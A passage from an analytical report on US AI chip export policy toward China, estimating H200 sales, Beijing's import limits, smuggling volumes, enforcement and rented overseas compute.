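| Unlimited H200s, largest case | 5.5 million | 8.4 million |

McGuire assumes another 4.5 million H200s in 2027, which would bring the stock to about 11.5 million H100e by the end of that year instead of 4 million. He wrote in December 2025, before the rule, and his numbers illustrate large-scale exports. The rule would allow no more than a third of his 2026 volume. He calculates that 3 million H200s would be about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026. Measured against Epoch AI's estimate of 23 million H100e, the share is 13%.

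He argues that 3 million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. The baseline without American chips supports this main conclusion, since China's annual additions reach only 1.8 million H100 equivalents in 2028.

Two other claims look too strong. IAPS concludes that sales at the cap, 890,000 H200s, would increase China's total processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline. That requires a baseline of at most 356,000 H100e, which is plausible as a low estimate of China's annual chip output but far below its stock. The same chips would increase the stock China owns at the end of 2026 by about 30%. The Institute for Progress says that a million H200s would provide about four times the compute that China could manufacture in 2026. That is true if China manufactures about 250,000 H100e, but if it manufactures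 1.1 million, the H200s would provide slightly less compute than its own production.

Some legal sales would also replace chips that Chinese developers would have obtained anyway. Phillips-Robins expects that if Nvidia sold only a few hundred thousand H200s, many would replace smuggled or rented chips. Neither kind of replacement adds to the compute that Chinese developers can use, though replacing rented chips does increase the stock China owns. The Institute for Progress expects legal sales to displace few Chinese chips, because Huawei can't meet domestic demand and Beijing can require companies to buy Huawei's products anyway.

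### Would chips for China mean fewer for American buyers?

How much compute the sales would add depends on whether Nvidia sells chips it already has or makes new ones. The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia could have had up to 950,000 H200s in stock in March 2026, including 250,000 made since the start of the year. That many would fill most or all of the cap.

Public evidence that Americans would have bought this stock is weak. Sales had collapsed, which suggests American buyers preferred Blackwells. But the median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, so the chips were still useful. The reported Chinese price of $27,000 is below American online prices of $30,000 to $34,000, but some large buyers may pay as little as $17,000. The think tank argues that if even one American customer wanted the chips at the Chinese price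 and couldn't get them, selling to China would take supply away from the United States. Only Nvidia's private order data could show whether there was such a customer.

Newly produced H200s compete with newer American chips for memory, packaging and TSMC's factory capacity, and suppliers reported shortages of all three for 2026. In early March, Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from the H200 to its newer Rubin chips while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. This suggests that capacity used to make H200s for China would otherwise serve American customers.

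We can estimate how much Blackwell production H200 sales displace from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) each chip uses. An H200 uses six HBM stacks, and a B200, an earlier Blackwell chip than the B300, uses eight of the same type. Each new H200 can therefore displace three quarters of a B200. At FP8, that is a loss of 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion operations per second, 1.7 times the 1,979 trillion China gains.

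If Nvidia sold China 2 million H200s, 950,000 of them from stock, making the other 1.05 million could reduce supply to its other customers by up to 1.8 million H100e. This upper bound assumes that memory makers can't expand production at all. Sales from stock alone would reduce that supply by far less.

The rule could therefore limit sales more than its cap does. BIS has not said how it will judge whether exports divert factory capacity. If it applied the condition literally while shortages lasted, it would have to reject exports of almost all newly made H200s, and Nvidia could sell only what it had in stock before the rule.

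### Tying sales to Chinese chips and relative compute

A guest commentary in AI Frontiers proposes a different limit. American companies could sell chips about as good as the best ones China makes in commercial quantities, but only as many as would preserve a fixed US lead in total compute. The commentary suggests a lead of 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below its estimate of the current ratio, which is between 9 and 12 to 1.

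The quality limit would exclude the H200 for now, because the chip outperforms Huawei's Ascend 910C in arithmetic and bandwidth. The limit would allow the H200 once Huawei could make the Ascend 960 in volume.

The quantity limit would be harder to apply because estimates of China's compute vary. About 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, or roughly 15 million H100e at the end of 2025. China owned about 1.8 million including smuggled chips and 1.1 million without them, so the ratio was either 8 or 14 to 1. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to stop sales whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1. That limit would have blocked sales at the end of 2025 if smuggled chips were counted, but not if they were excluded. He also wants the intelligence agencies to estimate the ratio once a year. AI Frontiers objects that a single mistake could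 then wrongly approve or block a whole year's orders.

A fixed ratio might also permit more exports than the January cap, which AI Frontiers considers too generous. If world compute grows as fast as Epoch AI's sales data suggest, the United States would have about 37 million H100e at the end of 2026. At a ratio of 9 to 1, China could own about 4.2 million, leaving room for 1.3 million H100e of American chips on top of the 2.9 million it would have anyway. Because American compute is growing much faster than Chinese production, that room would grow to over 6 million by the end of 2027, while the January cap would still be about one million.

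## How do Beijing and Chinese chipmakers respond to US policy?

In 2026 the Chinese government restricted purchases of Nvidia's H200 far more tightly than the US government did. The US rule from January would have allowed sales of roughly 0.8 to 1 million chips, but Nvidia probably sold only about 90,000 before it stopped shipping in November. Projections that considered only US policy were therefore much too high. Analysts disagree about the longer-run effects, particularly whether shutting out American chips helps Chinese chipmakers catch up.

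### The precedent of the H20

In July 2025, Washington began to license sales of Nvidia's H20, the weakened chip it had blocked in April. Fortune (2025) reported in late August that a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licences, but that the company's latest quarterly revenue included no H20 sales to China. This was a warning to forecasters that licences might not lead to sales, although the licences were only weeks old and paperwork could have caused the delay.

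Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter it reported in November 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. At $11,500 a chip, that is roughly 4,300 chips, compared with about a million that Nvidia made in 2024. Nvidia had expected large orders and blamed their absence on geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

Beijing had discouraged companies from buying the H20. In September 2025 it went further and ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and other firms to cancel purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. So by the time Trump approved the H200 in December, American licences had already led to almost no sales in one case.

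### From approval to the Hong Kong warehouses

Nvidia told Chinese customers that it would ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips from existing stock by mid-February 2026 and open orders for newly made ones in the second quarter, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of the chips.

Chinese officials had not yet agreed to let companies import H200s. Two ministries asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted and how they would use them, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. One option was to allow imports only if the companies also bought Chinese chips.

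In January, Beijing reportedly agreed to let in several hundred thousand Nvidia H200 chips. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which was apparently reacting to a change on the American side that the reports don't identify. Officials were also said to fear that someone could tamper with the chips, because the January rule sends them through the United States.

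Beijing seems to have settled on a compromise in July. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA, cites The Information as reporting that officials would allow limited purchases for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total. They wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). Over the following months, several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong.

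Demand was strong despite the pile-up. By the end of October, sellers on mainland China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, although the price includes the rest of the server. Nvidia reportedly charged about $27,000 per chip.

### How many chips did Nvidia sell?

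Nvidia has not published how many H200s it delivered to China, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter to 25 October. At the December 2025 price of $27,000 per chip, given in ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, relaying Reuters, that would be about 89,000 chips.

The price may have changed since then. Revenue of $2.4 billion would mean 141,000 chips at $17,000 each, the lowest reported price for large American buyers, or 71,000 at $34,000, the top of the American online range. Financial Express reports that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, so some of it may not be for H200s.

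Reports of individual deliveries suggest a similar number. If all ten approved companies had received 10,000 H200s each, the total would be 100,000, but the reported "several" probably means fewer than ten. Some chips also arrived through intermediaries, in quantities that Reuters' sources called small.

Revenue of $2.4 billion is far too little to cover the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong as well. Perhaps Nvidia still owns most of them and will record the sale only when a customer takes delivery, or it may have sold them to intermediaries elsewhere and not counted them as sales to China. The 600,000 figure, which comes from two anonymous sources, may also be wrong. If the $2.4 billion includes some of the chips in Hong Kong, fewer than 89,000 reached the mainland through official channels.

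Earlier quarters probably add little. Nvidia had delivered nothing by May, and in late August its forecast for the quarter still assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China (NVIDIA, 2026). Those chips then brought in $2.4 billion that quarter. The company had also misjudged Beijing, this time by being too pessimistic.

### Checking the forecasts

The table compares the estimate of 89,000 with the other numbers that a forecaster could have used for 2026.

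| H200s for China | Number | Multiple of estimated sales |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated sales, quarter to 25 October | 89,000 | 1 |
| Beijing's reported limit, July 2026 | under 200,000 | up to 2 |
| The Substrate's forecast | 440,000–730,000 | 5–8 |
| Reported in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 7 |
| US approvals, if all ten firms could buy 75,000 | 750,000 | 8 |
| January cap, as IAPS estimates it | 890,000 | 10 |
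| Chinese orders by December 2025 | over 2 million | over 22 |
| McGuire's large-scale case | 3 million | 34 |

McGuire and IAPS estimated the effects of hypothetical sales rather than predicting sales. The Substrate's forecast assumed that China would import at least half of the H200s the cap allowed.

If The Substrate was right about everything except the H200, China would acquire only about 150,000 to 170,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, around half the forecast of 320,000 and at the bottom of its 90% interval. However, The Substrate also forecast much less compute from Huawei than Epoch AI does. Combining Epoch AI's 880,000 H100e for Huawei with 89,000 H200s and The Substrate's allowance for smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad gives about 1.1 million H100e. The Substrate's forecast equals 740,000 to 1.2 million H100e, depending on the conversion rate, so its total may prove about right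 even though it was badly wrong about H200s, the largest component.

The H200 sales would add little to China's compute stock, raising the total at the end of 2026 from 2.9 million H100e to about 3 million. Sales up to the cap would have raised it to between 3.7 and 3.9 million. The chips in Hong Kong could make up most of the difference if Beijing let them in and companies installed them.

### Who decides how many chips arrive?

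A better projection would treat each party's decision as a separate limit:

H200s delivered = min(US licences, Chinese import approvals, Nvidia's shipments, buyers' orders)

For most of 2026, Beijing allowed in fewer chips than Washington had licensed (up to 750,000) or Chinese buyers wanted (over 2 million), so a looser US rule would probably have made no difference. Nvidia has made no new shipments to China since 17 November.

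Nvidia hasn't explained its decision. An analyst at the brokerage Pepperstone, quoted by CBS News, thought the company wanted to reassure regulators after the revelations about Huang. Nvidia also had little reason to send more H200s to China, which was refusing 600,000 of them. For the same reason, China may lose few chips from the halt in the short term. It would lose more if Nvidia still owns the chips in Hong Kong and decides to withdraw them.

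The terms in the formula also affect one another. Beijing's guidance in the spring was apparently a response to a US action, so a scenario that changes American policy shouldn't hold Chinese policy fixed. November's rule on rented compute could make Beijing either more or less willing to release the H200s. Chinese companies that lose capacity abroad will need more chips at home, but officials may also see the rule as more proof that China shouldn't depend on American suppliers.

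Beijing also does not treat all Nvidia chips alike. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards for over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The card performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, but Beijing had the companies cancel their orders for that chip a year earlier. One source said Nvidia might supply only 5 to 10% of what customers had asked for, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for these three companies. Projections that count only data-centre chips would miss these cards.

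### The argument that controls backfire

Nvidia argues that export controls help its Chinese rivals. A company that can't buy an H200 will buy Huawei's chips instead, which gives Huawei money to invest and customers who adapt their software to its products. Legal H200 sales would reduce both. In December 2025 Nvidia told Reuters that blocking all American exports had only benefited foreign competitors. Some writers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, make a similar case. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials came to believe that selling the H200 while withholding better chips could slow China's push for chip independence.

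The Institute for Progress and McGuire don't think sales would have that effect. Beijing subsidises Chinese chipmakers and reserves customers for them whatever Washington does, and those chipmakers already have more orders than they can fill. Their output depends on memory and manufacturing tools, so more demand can't raise it much.

If Nvidia is right, Chinese chip output should grow faster when American chips are unavailable than when they are on sale. Its critics' view implies that output should follow the supply of memory and chipmaking tools, and that nearly every American chip China imports should be a net addition to its stock.

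### Nvidia's market share

Huang has said that US restrictions reduced Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. This is the most common evidence for the argument that export controls backfire, but market share is a poor measure of how many chips China makes. If customers buy 90 American chips and 10 Chinese ones, and the American chips then become unavailable, the Chinese share rises from 10% to 100% even if Chinese production stays the same.

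Beijing is also responsible for part of the fall. The H20 was legal again from July 2025, but Chinese companies bought almost none. In October 2026, Nvidia's spokesperson blamed both outdated US controls and China's limits on imports.

"Effectively nothing" was also no longer true by then. If Chinese chipmakers produce 1.1 million H100e in 2026, they average about 275,000 a quarter. Nvidia's licensed sales to 25 October amounted to up to 89,000 H100e, or roughly 25% of the combined total. Limited imports therefore won back a substantial share in a single quarter, at least temporarily.

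### Chinese output and investment

Huawei's output rose from 180,000 H100e in 2024, when the H20 was widely available, to 530,000 in 2025, when H20 sales collapsed. Despite appearances, the timing of this increase does not fit Nvidia's prediction, because Huawei built its 2025 chips largely from stockpiles of foreign dies and memory, most of which it had secured before Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025.

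Huawei's 2026 sales also support the critics' view, because the company says it can't meet domestic demand even with record output. If a customer had bought an H200 instead of waiting for an Ascend, Huawei could have sold that Ascend to someone else.

Investment is a better test of Beijing's response to US policy than output, because new factories take years to build. China's main state fund for chipmaking, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first round came eight years before the US began to restrict AI chips, so Beijing already had reasons to subsidise the industry. The largest round came after those restrictions, but it is hard to isolate their effect by comparing the rounds, because Washington had already put Huawei on a trade blacklist a few months before the second.

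Chinese companies have reacted much more visibly to controls on parts and tools. They stockpiled memory and equipment before the rules took effect, and Huawei turned to slower memory for the Ascend 950PR. None of this was a response to losing Nvidia's chips, and selling China H200s seems unlikely to undo it.

The best evidence for Nvidia's position comes from Beijing, where officials hesitated over the H200 partly because they feared that imports would slow the domestic industry, according to ServerNews and Business Standard. The RTX orders may give them reason to worry, because Chinese companies want the cards mainly for inference, which officials had wanted to reserve for domestic chips. Buyers who can't get an H200 will evidently look for another Nvidia product before settling for a Chinese one.

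Yet the same fears make Nvidia's proposal less likely to work. Nvidia's sales can slow Huawei only if Beijing lets in enough chips to take customers from Huawei, and so far it has let in few. Beijing's July plan was to use H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and to protect the market for inference. Tying imports to purchases of domestic chips would go further, because each H200 imported would then bring Huawei or another Chinese company an extra order.

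### How large would the backfire have to be?

Under the baseline, Chinese factories would produce about 2.9 million H100e in 2027 and 2028 combined if China bought no American chips. If China instead bought 890,000 H200s, the full cap, the purchase would have to reduce Chinese production over those two years by about 30% to leave the country with no more compute at the end of 2028 than it would otherwise have had.

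That is roughly what would happen if CXMT took a year longer to expand its HBM production. H200 sales seem unlikely to cause such a delay, because CXMT earns most of its money from ordinary memory and its HBM sales are limited by how many working stacks it can make rather than by demand.

Over a longer period, a smaller effect would be enough. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 6 to 9 million H100e in 2030 if CXMT tripled its capacity. Reducing that one year's output by 10 to 15% would cancel out the entire 890,000. Lost revenue and a weaker software ecosystem could plausibly reduce output that much by then, particularly if memory were no longer the bottleneck and Huawei had to compete for customers. China would still have had the use of the H200s in the meantime.

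## How much could more chip smuggling add?

If smugglers brought twice as many chips into China in 2027 and 2028 as they probably did in 2025, and all of them were Blackwells, China would own about 9 million H100e at the end of 2028 instead of 5.8 million. Five times as many would raise the stock to nearly 13 million, but at 2025 prices buyers would spend over $70 billion a year. The current flow is very uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute, and the upper end would be more than half.

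### Two counts of the same chips

Epoch AI separately estimates how many chips are diverted from legitimate supply chains and how many traders resell inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of that compute. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. In the second, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia located only about 86,000 of them. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China, so Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from zero to 50,000 did.

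The calculation is roughly

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China / share of smuggling detected

With middling assumptions about each case, about 150,000 of the 282,000 H100e reached China. Epoch AI's median detection rate is 25%, which it bases partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 150,000 by 0.25 gives 600,000. A detection rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% about 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the unknown detection rate can explain almost all of the uncertainty. (A footnote in the report puts the top of the detection range at 60%, which would raise the low end to about 250,000.)

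Epoch AI estimates resale by multiplying the number of traders by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes 38 to 150 traders in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use traders. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. The low end of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the low end of either estimate, because a very low draw from one is usually averaged with a more typical draw from the other. The draws are independent, but the errors in the two estimates are probably related, because both rely on some of the same news reports, and the $1 billion of chips that journalists found on sale in mid-2025 may include some of the Supermicro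 chips. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

Epoch AI has included smuggled Nvidia chips in its ownership database since 30 April 2026. Adding those chips to a projection that starts from a later edition would count them twice.

### Earlier estimates and trade records

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first detailed estimate of chip smuggling to China, in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Extrapolating from known cases, they estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI converts their figure to H100e and compares it with ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025.

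| Year and source | Chips | H100e | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |

The chip counts are closer than the compute totals because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer chips, about half of them Blackwells in 2025. The agreement is only modest support because ChinaTalk built its 2025 figure on the CNAS model, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about traders from it. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

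Customs data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese importers have little reason to hide the chips from Chinese customs, since selling them is legal in China. At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 130,000 to 180,000 H100e. That is around half the low end of Epoch AI's interval, and it covers only imports from Malaysia.

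The gap doesn't prove smuggling. Two countries often record the same trade differently, especially when goods are only passing through, and some of the servers may not have contained AI chips. Prosecutors may also already know about some of the servers, so the 130,000 to 180,000 shouldn't be added to the 660,000.

Public shipping and procurement records capture far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips shipped through Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

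### Traces of Blackwells in Chinese models

A November 2026 study offers technical evidence that Chinese developers use Blackwells. According to *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026), the research group Unemployment Labs examined the weights of published models, the billions of numbers that determine their answers. Developers set the weights to random values before training, and the arrangement of those values depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Training leaves some of these values unchanged, such as those tied to words the model never encountered.

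The group found patterns matching Blackwell chips in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April. On a real B300, it exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights, according to the Russian site iXBT. For the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, but a B300 did not. The method also correctly identified the hardware for 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. Models from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese companies showed only Hopper patterns.

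This is good evidence that the four companies had access to Blackwells, but weak evidence of how many chips are in China. The patterns show which type of chip created the starting values, and the group infers that the same type was used for training. It estimates that the five largest runs used about 12,000 Blackwells, though The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that the group isn't confident in such numbers. That many Blackwells are equivalent to about 28,000 H100e, or 4% of Epoch AI's median. Even if all of them were smuggled, the true total could still be anywhere in Epoch AI's interval.

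The companies may also have rented the chips abroad, which was probably still legal when the study came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*. US officials have alleged both. One told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwells were believed to be in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with GB300s, a version of the Blackwell, and of using more of them in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*.

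### Doubling the flow, or multiplying it by five

The table adds finished chips smuggled after 2025 to the baseline path for China's stock, which includes none. We assume that smugglers moved 280,000 chips in 2026, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, and that any increase begins in 2027. We count each chip as a Blackwell, worth 2.3 H100e. Costs are based on the mid-2025 Chinese resale price implied by Epoch AI's figures, about $23,000 per H100e.

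| Chips smuggled each year, 2027–2028 | H100e a year | Cost a year | Added by the end of 2028 | Owned stock at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.8 million |
| 280,000 (same as 2025) | 640,000 | $15 billion | 1.9 million | 7.7 million |
| 560,000 (double) | 1.3 million | $29 billion | 3.2 million | 9.0 million |
| 1.4 million (five times) | 3.2 million | $73 billion | 7.1 million | 12.9 million |

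More than half of the gain in the doubled case comes from smuggling continuing at all, rather than from the doubling. The doubled flow is also within the uncertainty about what already happens, since Epoch AI's interval for 2025 reaches 751,000 chips. According to Mahadik, SemiAnalysis estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, which could be up to 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI's median through 2025 is 466,000, so either about a million more arrived in 2026 or one of the two estimates is badly wrong. The Substrate's forecast for 2026 was much lower, at 110,000 to 180,000 H100e for smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad combined.

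Smuggling 1.4 million chips a year looks implausible. That is nearly a quarter of the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell worldwide in 2026, and it would take more than 17 operations a year as large as the alleged Supermicro diversion. Doubling the smuggling flow would take seven such operations a year. The $73 billion cost is also prohibitive, because it is well above what TechInsights estimates Chinese companies would spend on unrestricted legal imports.

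Smuggled chips typically cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and buyers get no service from Nvidia. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reported that buyers preferred the B200 because it is easier to maintain than the more complex Grace Blackwell systems. Four of the six models in the weight study match Grace Blackwell systems, which slightly favours rental over smuggling as the explanation for those four.

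Developers may also struggle to assemble large clusters from smuggled chips. One trader described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips, and the largest order in Epoch AI's sources was for about 2,400. Batches of this size are enough to run models for users but far too small to train a leading model. A million smuggled H100e spread over hundreds of buyers would therefore be less useful for training than the same number in a few big data centres.

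### Why fewer legal chips mean more smuggling

Chinese companies smuggle chips largely because they can't get enough of them legally. Demand for smuggled chips will probably grow, because in November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping H200s and the US government restricted rented compute. Unofficial H200 prices on the mainland had already tripled in the year to October.

The simplest way to include smuggling in a projection is to set it at a fixed percentage of legal sales to China, but then smuggling falls to zero when legal sales do. A better model would start from the shortage:

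smuggled chips = min(K, f × (demand − domestic output − legal imports − rented chips))

where f is the share of the shortage that smugglers fill and K is the most they can move.

Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million H100e in a year, Chinese factories make 1.1 million, and nobody rents compute. The US could allow or ban the sale of 1 million H200s. If smuggling is 20% of legal sales, a ban reduces China's supply by 1.2 million H100e, because it stops the legal sales and 200,000 H100e of smuggling. If smugglers instead fill a quarter of the shortage, a ban raises smuggling from 225,000 to 475,000 H100e, so China's supply falls by 750,000 H100e.

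The Institute for Progress avoids the worst of this problem by setting smuggling at 4% of planned US output. But its H200 scenarios keep the same 4% whether China buys no H200s or millions of them, so legal sales have no effect on smuggling in those scenarios. Applying the 4% to later years would also make estimated smuggling grow with output, even if demand and enforcement stayed the same. Four percent of Nvidia's output is about 0.9 million H100e in 2026 and would be nearly 4 million in 2028.

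The 2025 H20 ban gives a rough idea of how much smuggling might replace lost legal imports. Epoch AI estimates that China had imported about 220,000 H100e of H20s from the chip's introduction in 2024 to the ban in April 2025, or very roughly 45,000 a quarter. In the three months after the ban, traders sold about 44,000 H100e of smuggled chips, based on the reported $1 billion in sales. Some of that trade would have happened anyway, so smugglers replaced only part of the lost compute. They replaced even less of its value for running models, because the H20 is unusually good at that. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban in July, although Beijing's own restrictions then kept H20s out.

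Legal H200 sales wouldn't end smuggling either, because the H200 is a poor substitute for a Blackwell. Tying smuggling to American output also makes some sense, since smugglers can divert more chips when Nvidia makes more. Epoch AI uses H100 production to spread its 2024 estimate over the year. Output is a sensible guide to K, but the shortage in China determines how many smuggled chips buyers want.

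### What enforcement could remove

Prosecutors have uncovered large smuggling schemes, but mostly after the chips had been shipped. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the California server company Earthmade Computer, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. One alleged shipment contained 100 H100 servers worth over $22 million, according to Gameblog's *Un PDG californien de la tech arrêté* (2026). At that price and eight chips per server, $300 million would buy about 11,000 H100s. Earthmade isn't on Epoch AI's list, so the case supports the view that much smuggling went undetected, but adding it would raise the alleged total by only 4%.

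The dollar value of a smuggling scheme can overstate how many chips reached China. In an earlier case, the Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, less than a third of what $160 million would buy at the price in the Earthmade case.

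Seizures in transit have been small so far. Malaysia began requiring permits for these chips in 2025. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that the country seized 30 servers worth $12.2 million in October 2026 and 72 servers in June. Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* adds that at least five linked cases involved chips worth over 100 million ringgit, or about $24 million. If each of the 102 servers held eight chips, they would contain about 800 in total, or 0.3% of Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled in a year. Malaysian officials did not name the destination.

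Stopping a few large operations could matter much more, since two alleged cases account for most of the known total. BIS has little money to do this. CNAS found that three reported smuggling cases likely made $140 million in profit, more than double the bureau's annual budget for enforcing export controls. It recommended raising BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million, paying whistleblowers a share of the fines, and requiring companies to notify BIS when controlled chips are exported or change hands.

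CNAS also wants chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip isn't in China. BIS could make regular proof a condition of export licences. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes a version that uses 5G mobile networks, and argues that current controls govern sales without checking where chips end up. Nvidia's policy of 30 November applies the idea to some foreign cloud companies. If checks became universal, the number of chips that failed to report would give a much better estimate of smuggling than indictments do. Exporters would also learn within weeks which customers had lost track of their chips. The checks would do little about the several hundred thousand smuggled chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to take part.

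## What would cutting off rented chips outside China take away?

If the US rule of November 2026 ended all large-scale renting abroad, Chinese companies could use about 2 million fewer H100e at the end of 2027. They would own about 4 million at that point. If providers kept their present chips running for Chinese customers but added no more, the loss would be about 1 million. Both estimates of the loss are rough, because cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese firms.

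### Why rented chips matter

The owned stock excludes rented chips because their owners control them and can give them to other customers. Counting them as Chinese would also double-count them in the world total. But ownership is a poor guide to how much compute a developer can use. As Epoch AI points out, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud providers, so they would appear to have next to none if only owned chips counted.

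Renting gives Chinese developers thousands of recent chips in one place, which is what they find hardest to buy. Oracle runs a cluster for ByteDance in Johor. ByteDance also planned to use 36,000 B200s (about 82,000 H100e) in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). Aolani said in March that it was operating only about $100 million of hardware, so most of that cluster did not yet exist.

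Tencent has a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, which relays Financial Times reporting, identifies the provider as Datasection, a former marketing company, and says Tencent is the only customer of its data centre near Osaka. The Carnegie Endowment expects Chinese customers to use much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under reservations of five to seven years.

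ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of all the compute available to Chinese companies in November 2026, but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. It puts the rented clusters at roughly 1.2 million H100e.

### How much do Chinese companies rent?

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower end adds up what Chinese companies reportedly rent, and the upper end is the total compute available for anyone to rent.

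For the upper bound, King starts with the 20 million H100e that chip companies sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. She removes sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that American frontier developers use leaves 11 million, and a further adjustment, apparently for buyers that Epoch AI could not identify, lowers the total to about 9 million.

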